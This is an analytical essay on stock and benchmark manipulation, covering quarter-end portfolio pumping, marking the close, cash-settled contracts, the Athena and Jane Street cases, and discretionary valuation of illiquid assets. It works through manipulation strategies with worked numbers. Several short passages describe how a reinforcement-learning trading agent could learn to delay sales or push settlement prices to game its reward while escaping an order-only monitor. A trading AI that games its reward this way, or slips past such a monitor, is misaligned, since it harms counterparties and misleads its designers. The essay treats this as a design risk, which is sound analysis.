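In 1991 the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that the law should not prohibit manipulation, partly because trading to move a price is a losing strategy. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg explain and respond to this reasoning in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (2018). Fischel and Ross thought that orders in a liquid market would barely move the price, since investors readily swap one stock for a similar one. If a purchase did move the price, because other traders suspected that the buyer knew something, a later sale would move it back for the same reason. The manipulator would buy at the ask and sell at the bid, lose money on average and eventually give up.

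Fox and colleagues answer that in an anonymous market any order might come from an informed trader, so orders generally do move prices. They add that buying can raise the price more than selling later lowers it. Before a company announces its earnings, traders worry that buyers have inside knowledge, so they raise their prices sharply in response to orders. After the announcement they worry less, so a manipulator can sell with less impact. This is the rising liquidity in Huberman and Stanzl's example, but exploiting it is risky. If real insiders are selling at the same time, the manipulator may have to buy a huge number of shares to move the price, and will still hold them when the bad news comes out. Fischel and Ross's argument therefore still partly holds for a trader who can gain only from buying and then selling the shares.

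The argument that moving a price does not pay has much less force when the trader, or an ally, holds something else whose value depends on that price. Fox and colleagues give an example from the 1980s. The investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn owned a large stake in Gulf & Western, whose chairman would buy the stake back only at the current market price. Boesky testified that he told a trader, John Mulheren, it would be great if the stock, then at $44.75, traded at $45. The next morning Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares and the price reached $45. Within ten minutes Boesky and Icahn called to sell the company their 6,715,700 shares, for $1,678,925 more than they would have received at the earlier price. The stock closed at $43.63, and Mulheren lost $64,406. A jury accepted that the purchases were a favour to Boesky, but an appeals court overturned Mulheren's conviction because the evidence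 of that purpose was too weak.

If the jury was right, each dollar lost on the trades brought in about $26 elsewhere. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2021) call this "uneconomic trading" in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*. It pays if the outside gain exceeds the cost of the trades, even when the price rises no more easily than it falls.

Fischel and Ross expected manipulators to learn from their losses and stop. A fund manager with a quarterly bonus learns to continue instead, because the reported gain arrives first and is 101 times as large as the real loss. The same is true of a trading agent whose reward values the shares it still holds at the closing price.

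## Quarter-end buying by fund managers

A manager who buys more of a stock just before a quarter ends can report a large gain at a small real cost. Outsiders can't easily tell how many managers do this, because they can see prices and fund values but not who placed which order. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs, mainly prices that rise just before a reporting date and fall just after it.

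In 1997 the journalist Jason Zweig described such a pattern in *Money* magazine. From 1985 to 1995, the average American stock fund beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 0.53% on the last trading day of the year. On the next trading day it lagged the index by 0.37%. Zweig suspected portfolio pumping, raising the prices of stocks a fund already owns to lift its reported performance. Carhart and colleagues tested this suspicion in several ways.

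### A rise on the last day and a fall on the next

The first test used daily returns for 2,829 funds from January 1985 to August 1997. The returns in the table are measured relative to the S&P 500 and given as differences from an ordinary day. On an ordinary day, about half of all funds beat the index.

| | Average fund, last day | Average fund, next day | Funds beating the index, last day | Funds beating the index, next day |
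|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the year | +0.53% | −0.25% | 80% | 37% |
| End of another quarter | +0.16% | −0.12% | 62% | 40% |
| End of another month | +0.02% | +0.07% | 52% | 58% |

The timing rules out some innocent explanations. Investors who sell losing stocks to save tax do so before the end of the year, so their selling cannot explain the rises at the ends of March, June and September. Monthly payments into retirement accounts would lift prices at every month-end, but funds barely rose at month-ends that did not also end a quarter. The rise and the fall also seem to have a common cause, because funds that rose most on the last day of a quarter tended to fall most the next day. Carhart and colleagues found no such relationship on ordinary days.

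The effect was largest for stocks whose prices are easiest to move. In fund indexes from the data company Lipper for 1992 to 2000, funds that hold small, fast-growing companies gained an extra 1.74% on the last day of the year and lost 0.96% on the next. Funds that hold large, fast-growing companies gained an extra 0.37% and then lost 0.33%.

### Which managers had a reason to pump

Zweig suspected that some managers who were slightly behind the S&P 500 with one day of the year left pushed their funds past it. If managers did this regularly, annual returns would bunch just above the index and leave a gap just below, as companies' reported earnings do around analysts' forecasts. Carhart and colleagues examined 15,541 annual fund returns from 1985 to 1998 and found no such bunching. Of those returns, 86 fell 0.1 percentage points short of the index, 81 matched it and 74 beat it by 0.1 points.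 The test could miss a small effect, because the index also moves on the last day and a manager cannot aim at it precisely. But returns did not bunch significantly above zero either, even though zero is a fixed target.

The other managers suspected of quarter-end buying were those already near the top. Earlier studies found that investors' money responds most strongly to differences among the top funds, which makes the reward convex. Few top funds stay there the next year, so their managers have the most to gain by raising this year's return at the expense of next year's. Narrowly missing the S&P 500 matters less to a mutual fund. A study that Carhart and colleagues cite found that beating the index brought mutual funds no significant new money.

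The fund returns fit this second motive. Funds in the top 5% for the year so far beat the index by an average of 1.11% on the last day, compared with 0.62% for other funds. The next day, the top funds trailed the index by 0.64% and the others by 0.35%. The ten leading funds of a single quarter showed a similar pattern at the end of that quarter. The other funds may have gained without any buying by their own managers, because funds tend to own the same stocks and one manager's purchases can raise the value of many portfolios.

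The lack of bunching and the larger rise among leading funds suggest that managers were responding to convex flows rather than trying to beat a benchmark. However, a bonus that rises steeply for top performance would produce the same pattern, and the tests cannot distinguish between convex flows and such a bonus.

If managers respond to rewards, then which managers pump should depend on how they are rewarded. Shackleton, Yan and Yao (2018), in *NAV Inflation and Impact on Performance in China*, studied up to 276 Chinese stock funds from 2004 to 2013. They found that funds inflated their values by an average of 0.23% at quarter-ends, and that the worst performers did so most. Earlier research had found that high returns did not attract new money to Chinese funds, so the top performers had less to gain from pumping. They also note that poor performers in Australia showed more signs of pumping.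 Their explanation, that managers at the bottom may have been trying to keep their jobs, is plausible, but they did not directly test whether fear of dismissal drove the trading.

### The last half-hour of trading

If managers were buying to influence closing prices, prices should rise shortly before the close. Carhart and colleagues tested this with records of American stock trades from 1993 to 1999, sorting companies into five groups by size. In the last half-hour of the year, stocks in the smallest group rose 1.12% more than usual, after allowing for market movements. At other quarter-ends they rose an extra 0.26%. For the largest companies, the extra rise was only 0.14% at year-end and 0.06% at other quarter-ends.

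The number of trades in the last half-hour was also above normal, by 17% at year-ends and 14% at other quarter-ends, with the peak in the final five minutes.

Tiny orders that put the day's last trade at the ask cannot explain most of the pattern. Prices rose more at year-ends than at other quarter-ends, but the share of stocks whose last trade was at the ask increased less.

Small stocks fell back on the first day of a new quarter, except at the start of a new year. Carhart and colleagues think other forces hid the fall then, since people stop selling losing stocks for tax reasons once the year is over. They may be right, but the December figures are still weaker evidence of pumping than those for March, June and September.

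The last test linked the price pattern to particular funds. The researchers compared the stocks that the top 10% of funds had listed in their most recent public reports with other stocks of similar size and recent performance. If someone had pushed up a stock's price at the end of the year, its return on the last day should be much higher than its return on the next day. In Carhart and colleagues' draft of October 2000, this gap was 0.51 percentage points larger for the stocks that top funds owned. A general movement in small stocks is unlikely to explain this result, but the evidence is still indirect because the researchers had no record of the funds' orders.

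### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy people and institutions. They typically report returns to their investors every month and charge fees that depend on performance. In *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2013) looked at the 25% of stocks in which hedge funds owned the largest share. After adjusting for the type of stock, they found that these stocks rose 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and fell 0.25% the next day. They say this suggests that some hedge funds manipulate prices.

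In the working paper, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2011), which covers 2000 to 2009, about half of the rise in stocks with above-average hedge fund ownership came in the last twenty minutes of trading, and prices began to fall as soon as the market opened the next morning. The rise was larger in illiquid stocks. The funds whose portfolios rose and fell most tended to be small and to own few stocks, so lifting one stock's price noticeably raised their returns.

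These funds also tended to be among the year's best performers, as in the mutual fund study. But funds that were down more than 2% for the month showed the pattern too. Their managers may have wanted to keep a large loss off the fund's record. Rewards other than the convex flow of new money could therefore make pumping worthwhile.

The rise was not strongest in stocks whose hedge fund owners had just received a lot of new money. It should have been if the innocent explanation were that funds receive money near the end of the quarter and spend it on stocks they already own. The rise also remained, though smaller, when the researchers measured ownership a month before the price change, so purchases on the day itself could not have produced the link between hedge fund ownership and the rise.

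Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether a small fund could afford to move prices. In the less liquid half of the market, a 1% price change in the last ten seconds before the close was associated with less than $500,000 of trading. In the closing trade itself, a 1% change was associated with between $1 million and $10 million of trading.

The same working paper found no significant effect for stocks that mutual funds owned heavily. This fits other evidence that mutual funds pumped up prices less after American regulators began bringing cases in 2001.

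### Objections from the fund industry and from Singapore

In July 2004, the Investment Company Institute, the trade association for American funds, replied to a journalist who had accused mutual funds of pumping on 30 June. Its *Reports of “Portfolio Pumping” by Mutual Funds* argues that managers have little reason to pump, because one day's returns make little difference to their funds' ratings or their own pay. The fund-rating company Morningstar bases its ratings on returns over three, five and ten years, and managers' pay generally depends on three or four years of performance. This is a fair point about ratings and pay, but it does not deal with the investors who choose funds from the annual rankings.

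The Investment Company Institute also objected to comparing funds that own small companies with the S&P 500. On 30 June some groups of funds beat the S&P 500 by almost 0.4%, but no group was more than 0.13% ahead of or behind an index of similar stocks. Index funds that tracked small or medium-sized companies also rose and then fell back, even though their managers have little ability or reason to push up prices.

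The comparison is not decisive, because a manager who pushes up a small stock also pushes up every index that includes it and every fund that tracks one of those indexes. Index funds would rise and fall whether or not active managers were pushing up prices. In the years that Zweig studied, small-company indexes also generally beat the market on the first day of the new year, while small-company funds lagged it. A difference between the kinds of stocks in the funds and in the indexes would not easily explain that. The Institute was right, however, that only the funds' trades could show who had moved the prices.

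*Portfolio Pumping in Singapore* (2015), published by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, casts doubt on whether the effect occurs there. It used Singapore Exchange records of every trade in 189 companies from 2003 to 2013. Stocks tended to rise on the last day of the year but did not fall back afterwards. Returns were positive in the last half-hour of a quarter, but also in the last half-hour of other days. Trading was busier than usual, but small trades made up a smaller share of it. The researchers had expected pumpers to raise that share by spending little. They concluded that pumping did not explain the year-end rise.

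Companies worth between 2 and 5 billion Singapore dollars showed some signs of pumping. Their shares rose significantly at quarter-ends, but the fall on the next day was small enough to be chance. The researchers also picked out individual stocks that had risen on the last day of the quarter and fallen on the next. These tended to be smaller and less liquid, and to have done badly during the quarter. That profile may help a regulator decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of pumping, because small, illiquid stocks have erratic prices and more of them would rise and fall like this by chance. The rise and fall of fund values is well documented in the United States but does not occur in every market.

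### What institutions bought and sold

Hu, McLean and colleagues (2014), in *The year-end trading activities of institutional investors*, had the evidence the earlier studies lacked. Their data came directly from investment managers' trading systems and ran from 1999 to 2010, according to a summary of the same title by Ang (2014). For each month, they compared the value of stock managers bought on the last day with the daily average over the last five days. They did the same for sales and allowed for changes in overall trading.

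Managers bought less at the end of the year, although their purchases should have increased if they had pumped prices mainly by buying. Sales decreased even more, so the balance still tilted towards buying, and Hu and colleagues conclude that prices were too high because institutions were not selling. The institutions that did buy tended to choose stocks in which they already had large positions, as a manager who wanted to lift a portfolio's value would. They did not tend to buy recent winners or sell recent losers, which managers might do to make their published holdings look better (window dressing).

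*Tape Painting* (Hu, McLean and colleagues, 2008), an earlier draft, covers more than 300 institutions from 1999 to 2005. It reports that institutions sold about 33% less on the last day of the year than at other month-ends. About 78% of them sold less than their recent average that day, against 64% at other month-ends. They made up for it with extra sales early in the new quarter. Prices also responded. The less of a stock institutions sold on the last day of a month, the more its return that day tended to exceed its return the next day, even controlling for purchases.

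Holidays seem unlikely to be the reason institutions sell less at the end of December. A holiday should reduce purchases about as much as sales, and it would not explain why institutions were especially reluctant to sell the stocks in which they had unusually large positions.

Carhart and colleagues could still be right about the 1980s and 1990s, because the two studies cover different years and different groups of investors. Daily totals also cannot show whether a manager moved purchases from earlier in the day to the last five minutes, and an average over hundreds of institutions can hide a few that bought aggressively. The cause of the price pattern is therefore less certain than the pattern itself. Institutions very probably contributed to it, but in the best trade data they did so mainly by holding back sales.

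### Evidence of intent

These statistics can't show why a manager placed an order or held one back, but some legal cases can. Carhart and colleagues describe a Canadian firm, RT Capital Management, that admitted marking up prices at month-ends and quarter-ends between October 1998 and March 1999. It paid 3.08 million Canadian dollars to settle. Investigators suspected its managers of making the purchases through outside accounts, in which case the funds' own trading records would not have shown them.

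Singapore's financial regulator sued Pheim Asset Management and Tan Chong Koay over trading in United Envirotech during the last three days of December 2004. According to CFA Institute, a court found in 2010 that they had created a false or misleading appearance of the stock's price, and an appeal court upheld the decision the next year. Trading in a single stock hardly affects a market-wide average, so this case does not contradict the study's mostly negative results.

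Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, openly described the practice in a 2006 interview that Ben-David and colleagues quote. He said a manager who owned stocks and wanted results to look better would buy more of some of them and "make sure that they are higher". He suggested that $5 million or $10 million was enough.

Some managers have therefore moved prices deliberately, and others probably did too, since the effect is larger among funds with more to gain. But the cases are too few to show how common the practice was. They also concern purchases, and it would be much harder to prove why a manager did not sell.

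### Raising a score by not selling

Suppose the manager who owns a million shares at $20 has already decided to sell 20,000 of them. On the last afternoon of the quarter, other investors want to buy 20,000. If the manager sells to them, the price stays at $20, and the fund has $400,000 in cash and 980,000 shares worth $19.6 million, or $20 million in all. If the manager waits until the next morning, the buyers have to bid the price up to find other sellers. If the stock closes at $20.20, the fund reports $20.2 million, so waiting adds $200,000 to the score even though the manager placed no orders.

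A manager who postpones a sale, rather than pumping by buying, doesn't have to find cash, pay a higher price for new shares or leave a record of purchases. The fund risks bad news arriving overnight, but Hu and colleagues point out that a delayed sale adds no trading costs and is probably hard to detect. It also falls outside the SEC's definition of marking the close, because the manager does not trade.

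A trading agent could learn to do the same, since it can normally choose to trade zero shares. If its sales push prices down, selling just before a valuation lowers the value of its remaining holdings, and waiting until just afterwards avoids affecting that valuation. Training can therefore reinforce the delay, particularly if an episode ends at the valuation. A rule against late purchases would not prevent this, and a monitor that examined only the agent's orders would find nothing suspicious. The designer would have to compare the agent's sales just before a valuation with its sales at other times, as Hu and colleagues did with the institutions.

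## Trading near the close to move a settlement price

A fund manager who inflates a quarter-end price has to report the loss when the price falls back, but a trader whose contract pays out on the inflated price keeps the payment even if the price returns to normal the next morning.

A cash-settled contract pays an amount that depends on a benchmark, without delivery of the underlying asset. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of cattle futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The benchmark is the average American sale price per pound over the past seven days. Each contract covers 50,000 pounds, so a one-cent rise in the benchmark moves $500 from the seller to the buyer. Many other contracts settle on closing prices, which gives their holders a reason to mark the close.

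### Why the gain lasts

Suppose a trader has a cash-settled contract that pays $1 million for every dollar a stock closes above $20. Just before the close, the trader buys 20,000 shares, and the price climbs from $20 to $20.20. The contract pays $200,000. The shares cost an average of $20.10, so the trader loses about $2,000 by selling them gradually at $20 over the following days. That leaves a profit of $198,000, at the expense of whoever sold the contract.

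In general, if the contract covers N shares, the trader buys q, and each share bought raises the price by L, then

contract gain = LNq

trading loss = Lq²/2.

The profit is largest when q = N, where it equals LN²/2, so doubling the contract position quadruples the maximum profit. Price impact would not stay linear for purchases that large, but the formula shows why a big contract position matters more than a big holding of the stock.

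Kumar and Seppi (1992) analysed this strategy in a model where competing dealers set the price of the underlying asset. The dealers can't tell which orders come from people with inside information, so a manipulator who knows nothing about the asset can still move its price. The manipulator first takes a futures position, while other traders can't tell which way the manipulator will push the price, and then trades the asset just before settlement. Fischel and Ross's argument that manipulation deters itself does not apply to the futures contract, because the contract settles at the benchmark without a sale. The profit shrinks towards zero as more manipulators compete.

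Benchmarks also reduce the amount of trading a manipulator needs, because a benchmark usually records only a small part of a market and the manipulator has to move prices only in that part. Moving the price of a whole market can be very expensive. Verstein (2015), in *Benchmark Manipulation*, puts daily trading in gold at more than $240 billion.

The payoff can also come from a contract that isn't a derivative, such as a merger agreement. *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, describes a 1999 agreement between two American companies that tied the acquisition price to an average of closing prices over ten days. Baron Capital, a broker whose clients owned a large stake in the acquiring company, manipulated those prices. It made the last trade on seven of the ten days and accounted for 78% of the volume over the period.

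An RL trading agent would have the same incentive if its reward included payouts from cash-settled contracts. Requiring the agent to end each episode with no shares would not remove this incentive, because the contract pays in cash.

### How large a contract market can safely grow

Contracts tied to a benchmark price often cover far more of an asset than is traded to set that price. Zhang argues that this need not cause much trouble if enough traders compete in the underlying market, even though it seems to encourage manipulation.

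In Zhang's model an auction sets the benchmark, and traders value each additional unit of the asset less than the one before. Someone who buys extra units to raise the benchmark ends up with more than they want, which is a cost. A trader's capacity share is the slope of that trader's demand curve divided by the slope of the whole market's. It measures how much of the market's response to a price change comes from that trader. Zhang shows that, approximately,

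extra units bought = capacity share × units of contract held.

A trader with a capacity share of 5% and contracts on 1,000 tonnes of metal would buy about 50 extra tonnes. In a competitive market the other traders cut back their purchases as soon as the price rises, so the manipulator buys a lot of unwanted metal before the benchmark has moved far.

Zhang estimates from American regulators' reports on large traders that the largest trader's capacity share ranges from about a tenth to a third across markets. With a share of a tenth, contract volume could be about ten times underlying volume before manipulation substantially distorted the benchmark, but with a share of a third, manipulation might be a concern even if contract volume were not much larger than underlying volume.

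The London gold price, which is set in two auctions a day, seems fairly hard to manipulate. Even if the auction's participants held contracts on five to ten times as much gold as they traded there, manipulation would add only about 4% to 15% to the variance of price changes between auctions. The VIX, an index of stock market volatility calculated from option prices, seems much more vulnerable. It gives weight to some options that people rarely trade except on the days when VIX contracts settle. Zhang's model predicts that manipulation would contribute about 22 times as much variance to the index as true changes in volatility do.

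These estimates depend on how much a manipulator minds being left with the asset. A trader who can quickly sell it elsewhere hardly minds. In Zhang's terms, that trader has a large capacity share, even if they normally trade very little of the asset.

### A laboratory market

Manipulation's effect on a real market is hard to measure because nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Court cases are a poor guide too. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš cite anecdotal evidence that prosecutors pursue only a small proportion of manipulation, and that the prosecuted cases differ systematically from the rest. They therefore ran an experiment in which they knew the asset's true value.

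They recruited 96 business-school students, who traded in groups of 12 for 16 rounds of 200 seconds each. A share was worth 20, 40 or 80 units of experimental money. Each student received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values, so the group as a whole had enough information to work out the right one. In some sessions, the researchers secretly made one student a manipulator in half of the rounds. That student's payoff was

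15 × (closing price − median price) + 250,

whatever the share was really worth. The others knew that there might be a manipulator, but not when or who.

Manipulators tended to sell shares in the middle of a round to raise cash, then buy heavily in the last ten seconds. Their presence made prices less accurate by an average of 4.8 units during the round and 10.3 units in the last ten seconds. The 10.3 units equal 13% of the value of the most valuable shares and 52% of the value of the least valuable.

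An earlier experiment by Hanson and colleagues found that manipulators could not distort prices, even though they made up half of the 12 traders. Those manipulators gained from high prices throughout the session, and the other traders counteracted them. When only the last trade counted, a single manipulator could distort the price. Some students tried to profit by offering more shares for sale at the end, but not enough to keep the price down.

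The possibility of manipulation also reduced liquidity. Spreads were wider and trading volume was lower even in rounds without a manipulator, probably because students could no longer be sure that a purchase reflected a genuine clue. Students were also no better than chance at spotting manipulation. When a manipulator was present, 49% of their guesses were right.

In another version, manipulators paid a penalty if at least eight of the other 11 students guessed that they had traded. About 22% chose not to manipulate, and the rest bought less aggressively and a little earlier. Prices were no longer significantly less accurate than in the sessions without manipulation, but spreads stayed wide. A market of 12 students is much thinner than a stock exchange, so the effects may not be the same size there. The contrast with Hanson and colleagues' result is more informative, because the experiments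 were similar except for the number of manipulators and their rewards.

### Athena's last two seconds

In its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, the SEC (2014) charged Athena Capital Research over trades in the final two seconds of the trading day. The firm was relatively small, but from June to December 2009 it accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close.

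Athena took advantage of Nasdaq's closing auction, whose price cannot be too far from the price just before the close. Ten minutes before the end of trading, Nasdaq publishes each stock's imbalance between buyers and sellers in the auction. According to the SEC and to Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014), a law firm's newsletter, the scheme worked as follows when there were too many buyers:

1. After Nasdaq published the imbalance, Athena placed an order to sell in the auction. Algorithms that it named Collars gave its orders priority over other firms', and the auction at least partly filled more than 98% of them.
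2. Athena bought shares in ordinary trading to cover the sale.
3. In the last two seconds an algorithm named Gravy bought aggressively and pushed up the price.
4. Nasdaq used the inflated price to set the closing price, at which Athena sold.

In an invented example, suppose Athena has agreed to sell 50,000 shares in the auction. Beforehand, it buys 40,000 at $20 and the last 10,000 at an average of $20.025 as the price climbs to $20.05. It spends $1,000,250 and sells the shares in the auction at $20.05 for $1,002,500, a profit of $2,250. If the price had stayed at $20, it would have made nothing. When there were too many sellers, Athena did the reverse, agreeing to buy in the auction and selling beforehand to push the price down.

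Athena's sale did not push the price back down, because the auction already had more buyers than sellers. Athena bought when few shares were available and sold when demand was high, much like the trader in Huberman and Stanzl's example of rising liquidity.

In internal emails, Athena called its strategy "owning the game", which suggests it understood its effect on prices. It paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court ruled on them.

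### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has alleged manipulation by Jane Street, an American trading firm, on a much larger scale. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, contains SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025. Most of the allegations concern options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. A call option pays out if the index finishes above a certain level, and a put option pays out if it finishes below. The final level depends on the stocks' volume-weighted average price (VWAP) over the last half-hour of trading, where each trade is weighted by its size.

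On 17 January 2024, when one set of options expired, the options traded were equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the 12 underlying stocks. Counting futures as part of the underlying market lowers the ratio to 98, still far above the ratio of about ten that Zhang considers tolerable in the more competitive markets. Turnover exaggerates the danger, though, because many traders close their option positions before settlement.

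SEBI's main example of marking the close is 10 July 2024:

1. Jane Street traded relatively little in the bank stocks until 2:30 p.m. By then its options amounted to a bet against the index worth 272 billion rupees of stock.
2. Over the last hour it sold about 28 billion rupees of bank stocks, futures on those stocks and futures on the index. It accounted for more than 35% of trading in the stock futures.
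3. Meanwhile its bet against the index grew to 442 billion rupees.
4. The options expired, and Jane Street made 2.25 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

The bet was almost 16 times as large as the sales. If the sales' effect on the price was linear and faded completely, each rupee lost on the sales would have brought in about 32 rupees on the options.

SEBI alleges a different pattern on 15 of the 21 days in the order, in which the firm pushed the index one way and then the other. On the morning of 17 January 2024, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees of bank stocks and futures. The index rose more than 600 points in the first eight minutes, which made calls more expensive and puts cheaper. The firm sold calls and bought puts, building a bet against the index worth 321 billion rupees by late morning. It sold the stocks and futures during the rest of the day, losing 0.6 billion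 rupees on them and making 7.3 billion on the options. SEBI argues that the stock trades made no economic sense on their own.

The evidence that Jane Street traded aggressively is stronger than the evidence of how far it moved the index. SEBI compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the price of the trade before and added up the differences. For the firm's share purchases on the morning of 17 January, the differences add up to a rise of 49,048 index points, while those for everyone else's trades add up to a fall of 49,194. The index stayed within a range of about 1,200 points all day. A buyer who keeps paying the ask after other people sell at the bid can produce a large total on this measure without moving the price.

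In SEBI's own figures for 10 July, Bank Nifty futures rose from 52,283 to 52,312 over the last hour, although SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index near the close. Jane Street's selling may have prevented a larger rise, but to show that, SEBI would need to estimate the price without the selling. SEBI also picked most of the Bank Nifty days from the 30 on which the firm earned most from Bank Nifty options, so the high profits on those days are weak evidence of manipulation.

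Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". An option position's delta is the amount of stock that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index, and traders often buy or sell stock to offset it. The purchases on the morning of 17 January offset only about a seventh of the firm's bet against the index. The sales on 10 July are harder to explain this way, because selling stock adds to a bet on a fall. They could make sense if the firm was selling stocks and futures it had held to hedge the expiring options, but SEBI says the firm was buying puts and selling calls during the same hour, which would have increased its need for that hedge.

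In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, NSE had warned the firm about its trading. SEBI alleges that Jane Street marked the close again that May, this time by pushing up a broader index, the Nifty 50. In July SEBI barred the firm from the market and said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees. Fortune (2025) put that at $570 million, compared with the $4.3 billion the firm had made from trading in India over a little more than two years. Later that month, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that most of the restrictions would end once the firm placed the money in escrow.

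SEBI's findings are still provisional. Jane Street denies manipulation and has appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. In September 2026 it told the tribunal that investigations by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The firm also wants order logs and details of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal put off its decision on the request for records (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*).

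### Hedging a client's order at the currency fix

Banks face similar suspicions when they trade currencies for clients at a benchmark rate called the fix. Investors use the fix to value foreign holdings and to check whether they got a fair price. When Verstein wrote in 2015, the leading currency benchmarks were based on about 2% of the market, using prices from a single trading venue during a two-minute window.

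Suppose a client asks a bank to sell it €200 million at the fix, whatever the rate turns out to be. The bank doesn't have the euros yet, so it will lose money if it waits and has to pay more than the fix. If it buys them evenly during the two-minute window, its average price will be close to the fix and it will roughly break even, although its buying might push the fix up. Verstein cites former traders' estimates that it takes at least €200 million to move an exchange rate.

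The bank could instead buy €150 million before the window at $1.1000 and the remaining €50 million during it. If the fix is $1.1010, the bank spends $220.05 million, receives $220.2 million from the client and makes $150,000. Buying early may be a sensible way to spread out a large order, and the profit may be fair payment for risk, since the bank would lose $150,000 if the fix were $1.0990. But a manipulator could place the same orders, hoping that buying the last €50 million would push up the rate the client pays.

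We cannot tell the two apart from the rise in the fix, because a bank that bought all €200 million in the window might raise the rate even more. Sales elsewhere would be better evidence. Verstein describes a manipulator who buys aggressively on the venue that supplies the benchmark while selling aggressively on others, which a bank that only wanted to fill its client's order would have no reason to do. Without such sales, the difference lies in the bank's purpose, which regulators often try to prove from traders' emails and phone calls.

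## Valuations set by the manager when there is no market price

A trader has to place orders to move a closing price or a benchmark, and those orders cost money and leave a record. A manager whose fund holds private loans or unlisted companies can raise the score by changing an assumption in a spreadsheet. Outsiders rarely see those assumptions, so most of the evidence comes from patterns in the values managers report.

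### Three levels of fair value

The fair value of a private loan, its estimated price in an orderly sale, depends on market conditions and on the borrower's performance and risk, as the valuation firm Kroll explains. Accounting standards sort fair values into three levels, according to the information behind them:

- A Level 1 value is the quoted price of the identical asset in an active market, such as the closing price of a listed stock.
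- A Level 2 value rests on other market data, such as recent prices of similar bonds.
- A Level 3 value rests on at least one significant input that nobody can observe in a market. Most private loans and stakes in private companies are Level 3 assets.

Suppose a fund has lent a private company $10 million at 10% interest. The company pays the interest once a year and will repay the loan in three years. To value the loan by discounted cash flow, the manager chooses a discount rate r, the annual return a buyer would demand, and reduces each payment according to how far away it is. In millions of dollars,

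value = 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 11/(1 + r)³.

The loan is worth $10 million at a discount rate of 10%, $9.76 million at 11%, and $9.52 million at 12%.

Market interest rates are public, so part of the discount rate is easy to check. The rest compensates the buyer for the risk of default and the difficulty of reselling the loan, and there is no market price from which to tell how much compensation a buyer would want. If 11% and 12% are both defensible, the manager can add about $236,000, or 2.4% of the loan, to the mark by choosing 11%. If the fund holds only loans like this one and borrowed half the money it lent, the same choice changes its NAV by about 5%. The effect is larger for longer loans. With five years left instead of three, the mark would move by 3.5% of the loan.

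### Missing small losses in hedge funds

If managers raise their valuations slightly to avoid reporting losses, a chart of many funds' returns should show too many results just above zero and too few just below. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, found this pattern when they analysed the monthly returns of more than 4,200 hedge funds. Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008) reports that nearly 10% of returns were distorted.

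The kink appeared among funds of all ages, including funds that had closed, so gaps in the database probably didn't cause it. It was absent from funds that held liquid assets such as common stock, and from the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool combined returns into two-month periods, which suggests that small gains tended to reverse the next month.

But performance fees can produce a kink without any misreporting, as Jorion and Schwarz (2014) show in *Are hedge fund managers systematically misreporting?* A 20% fee on gains turns a 1% gain into 0.8% but leaves a 1% loss unchanged. Fees therefore squeeze small gains into a narrower range, which makes the chart about 25% taller just above zero. They estimate that this accounts for almost all of the kink in one large group of funds with liquid holdings.

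Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, found a different cause in confidential reports that Australian pension funds had sent to their regulator. The data cover 12,412 quarterly returns and list income, such as dividends and rent, separately from changes in asset values. Total returns had a kink at zero, but changes in value did not. Stocks that had lost value tended to pay higher dividends, which lifted many funds from a small loss to a small gain. Chan found the same kink in the returns of listed American stocks, where no manager sets the price.

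A kink in total returns is therefore weak evidence of manipulation by itself. Chan's explanation also covers the two-month result, because dividends matter less over longer periods. Fees and dividends less easily explain why the kink disappears just before an audit, so that result still points towards misreporting. Chan's data cannot rule out misreporting by hedge funds, because the pension funds held only 10% to 20% of their money outside stocks and fixed income, which left their managers little room to affect the total.

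### Different marks on the same bond

When several funds own the same asset, researchers can compare their marks without guessing what returns should look like. Cici, Gibson and Merrick (2011), in *Missing the marks?*, compared the marks that American mutual funds gave identical corporate bonds at the end of the same month. The marks differed substantially, especially on risky bonds, long-term bonds and small issues, and when bond prices were volatile.

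Many corporate bonds trade so rarely that funds rely on estimates from pricing services, which combine dealers' quotes with prices of similar bonds. Managers can challenge an estimate they consider unreasonable. Cici and colleagues found that funds sometimes valued the same bond differently. Some of these differences were innocent, since some funds used the price at which they could sell a bond and others used the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. But there were also patterns consistent with smoothing, in which managers value bonds slightly too high in bad months and slightly too low in good ones. Smoothing makes a fund look safer than it is, even if it doesn't raise the fund's average return.

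In July 2002, the American securities industry's regulator began publishing the price of each trade in the largest investment-grade bonds. Cici, Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Market Transparency and the Marking Precision of Bond Mutual Fund Managers*, measured the range containing the middle half of funds' marks on each bond. For the bonds with newly published prices, this range was 24% narrower in the six months after the change than in the six months before. It was 52% narrower when the researchers allowed three months for funds and pricing services to adapt.

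Cici and colleagues conclude that professional managers had lacked information. That is probably right, but the decline doesn't rule out bias, because published prices make a dishonest mark harder to defend as well as helping honest managers find the right one.

### Private-equity marks while the manager raises the next fund

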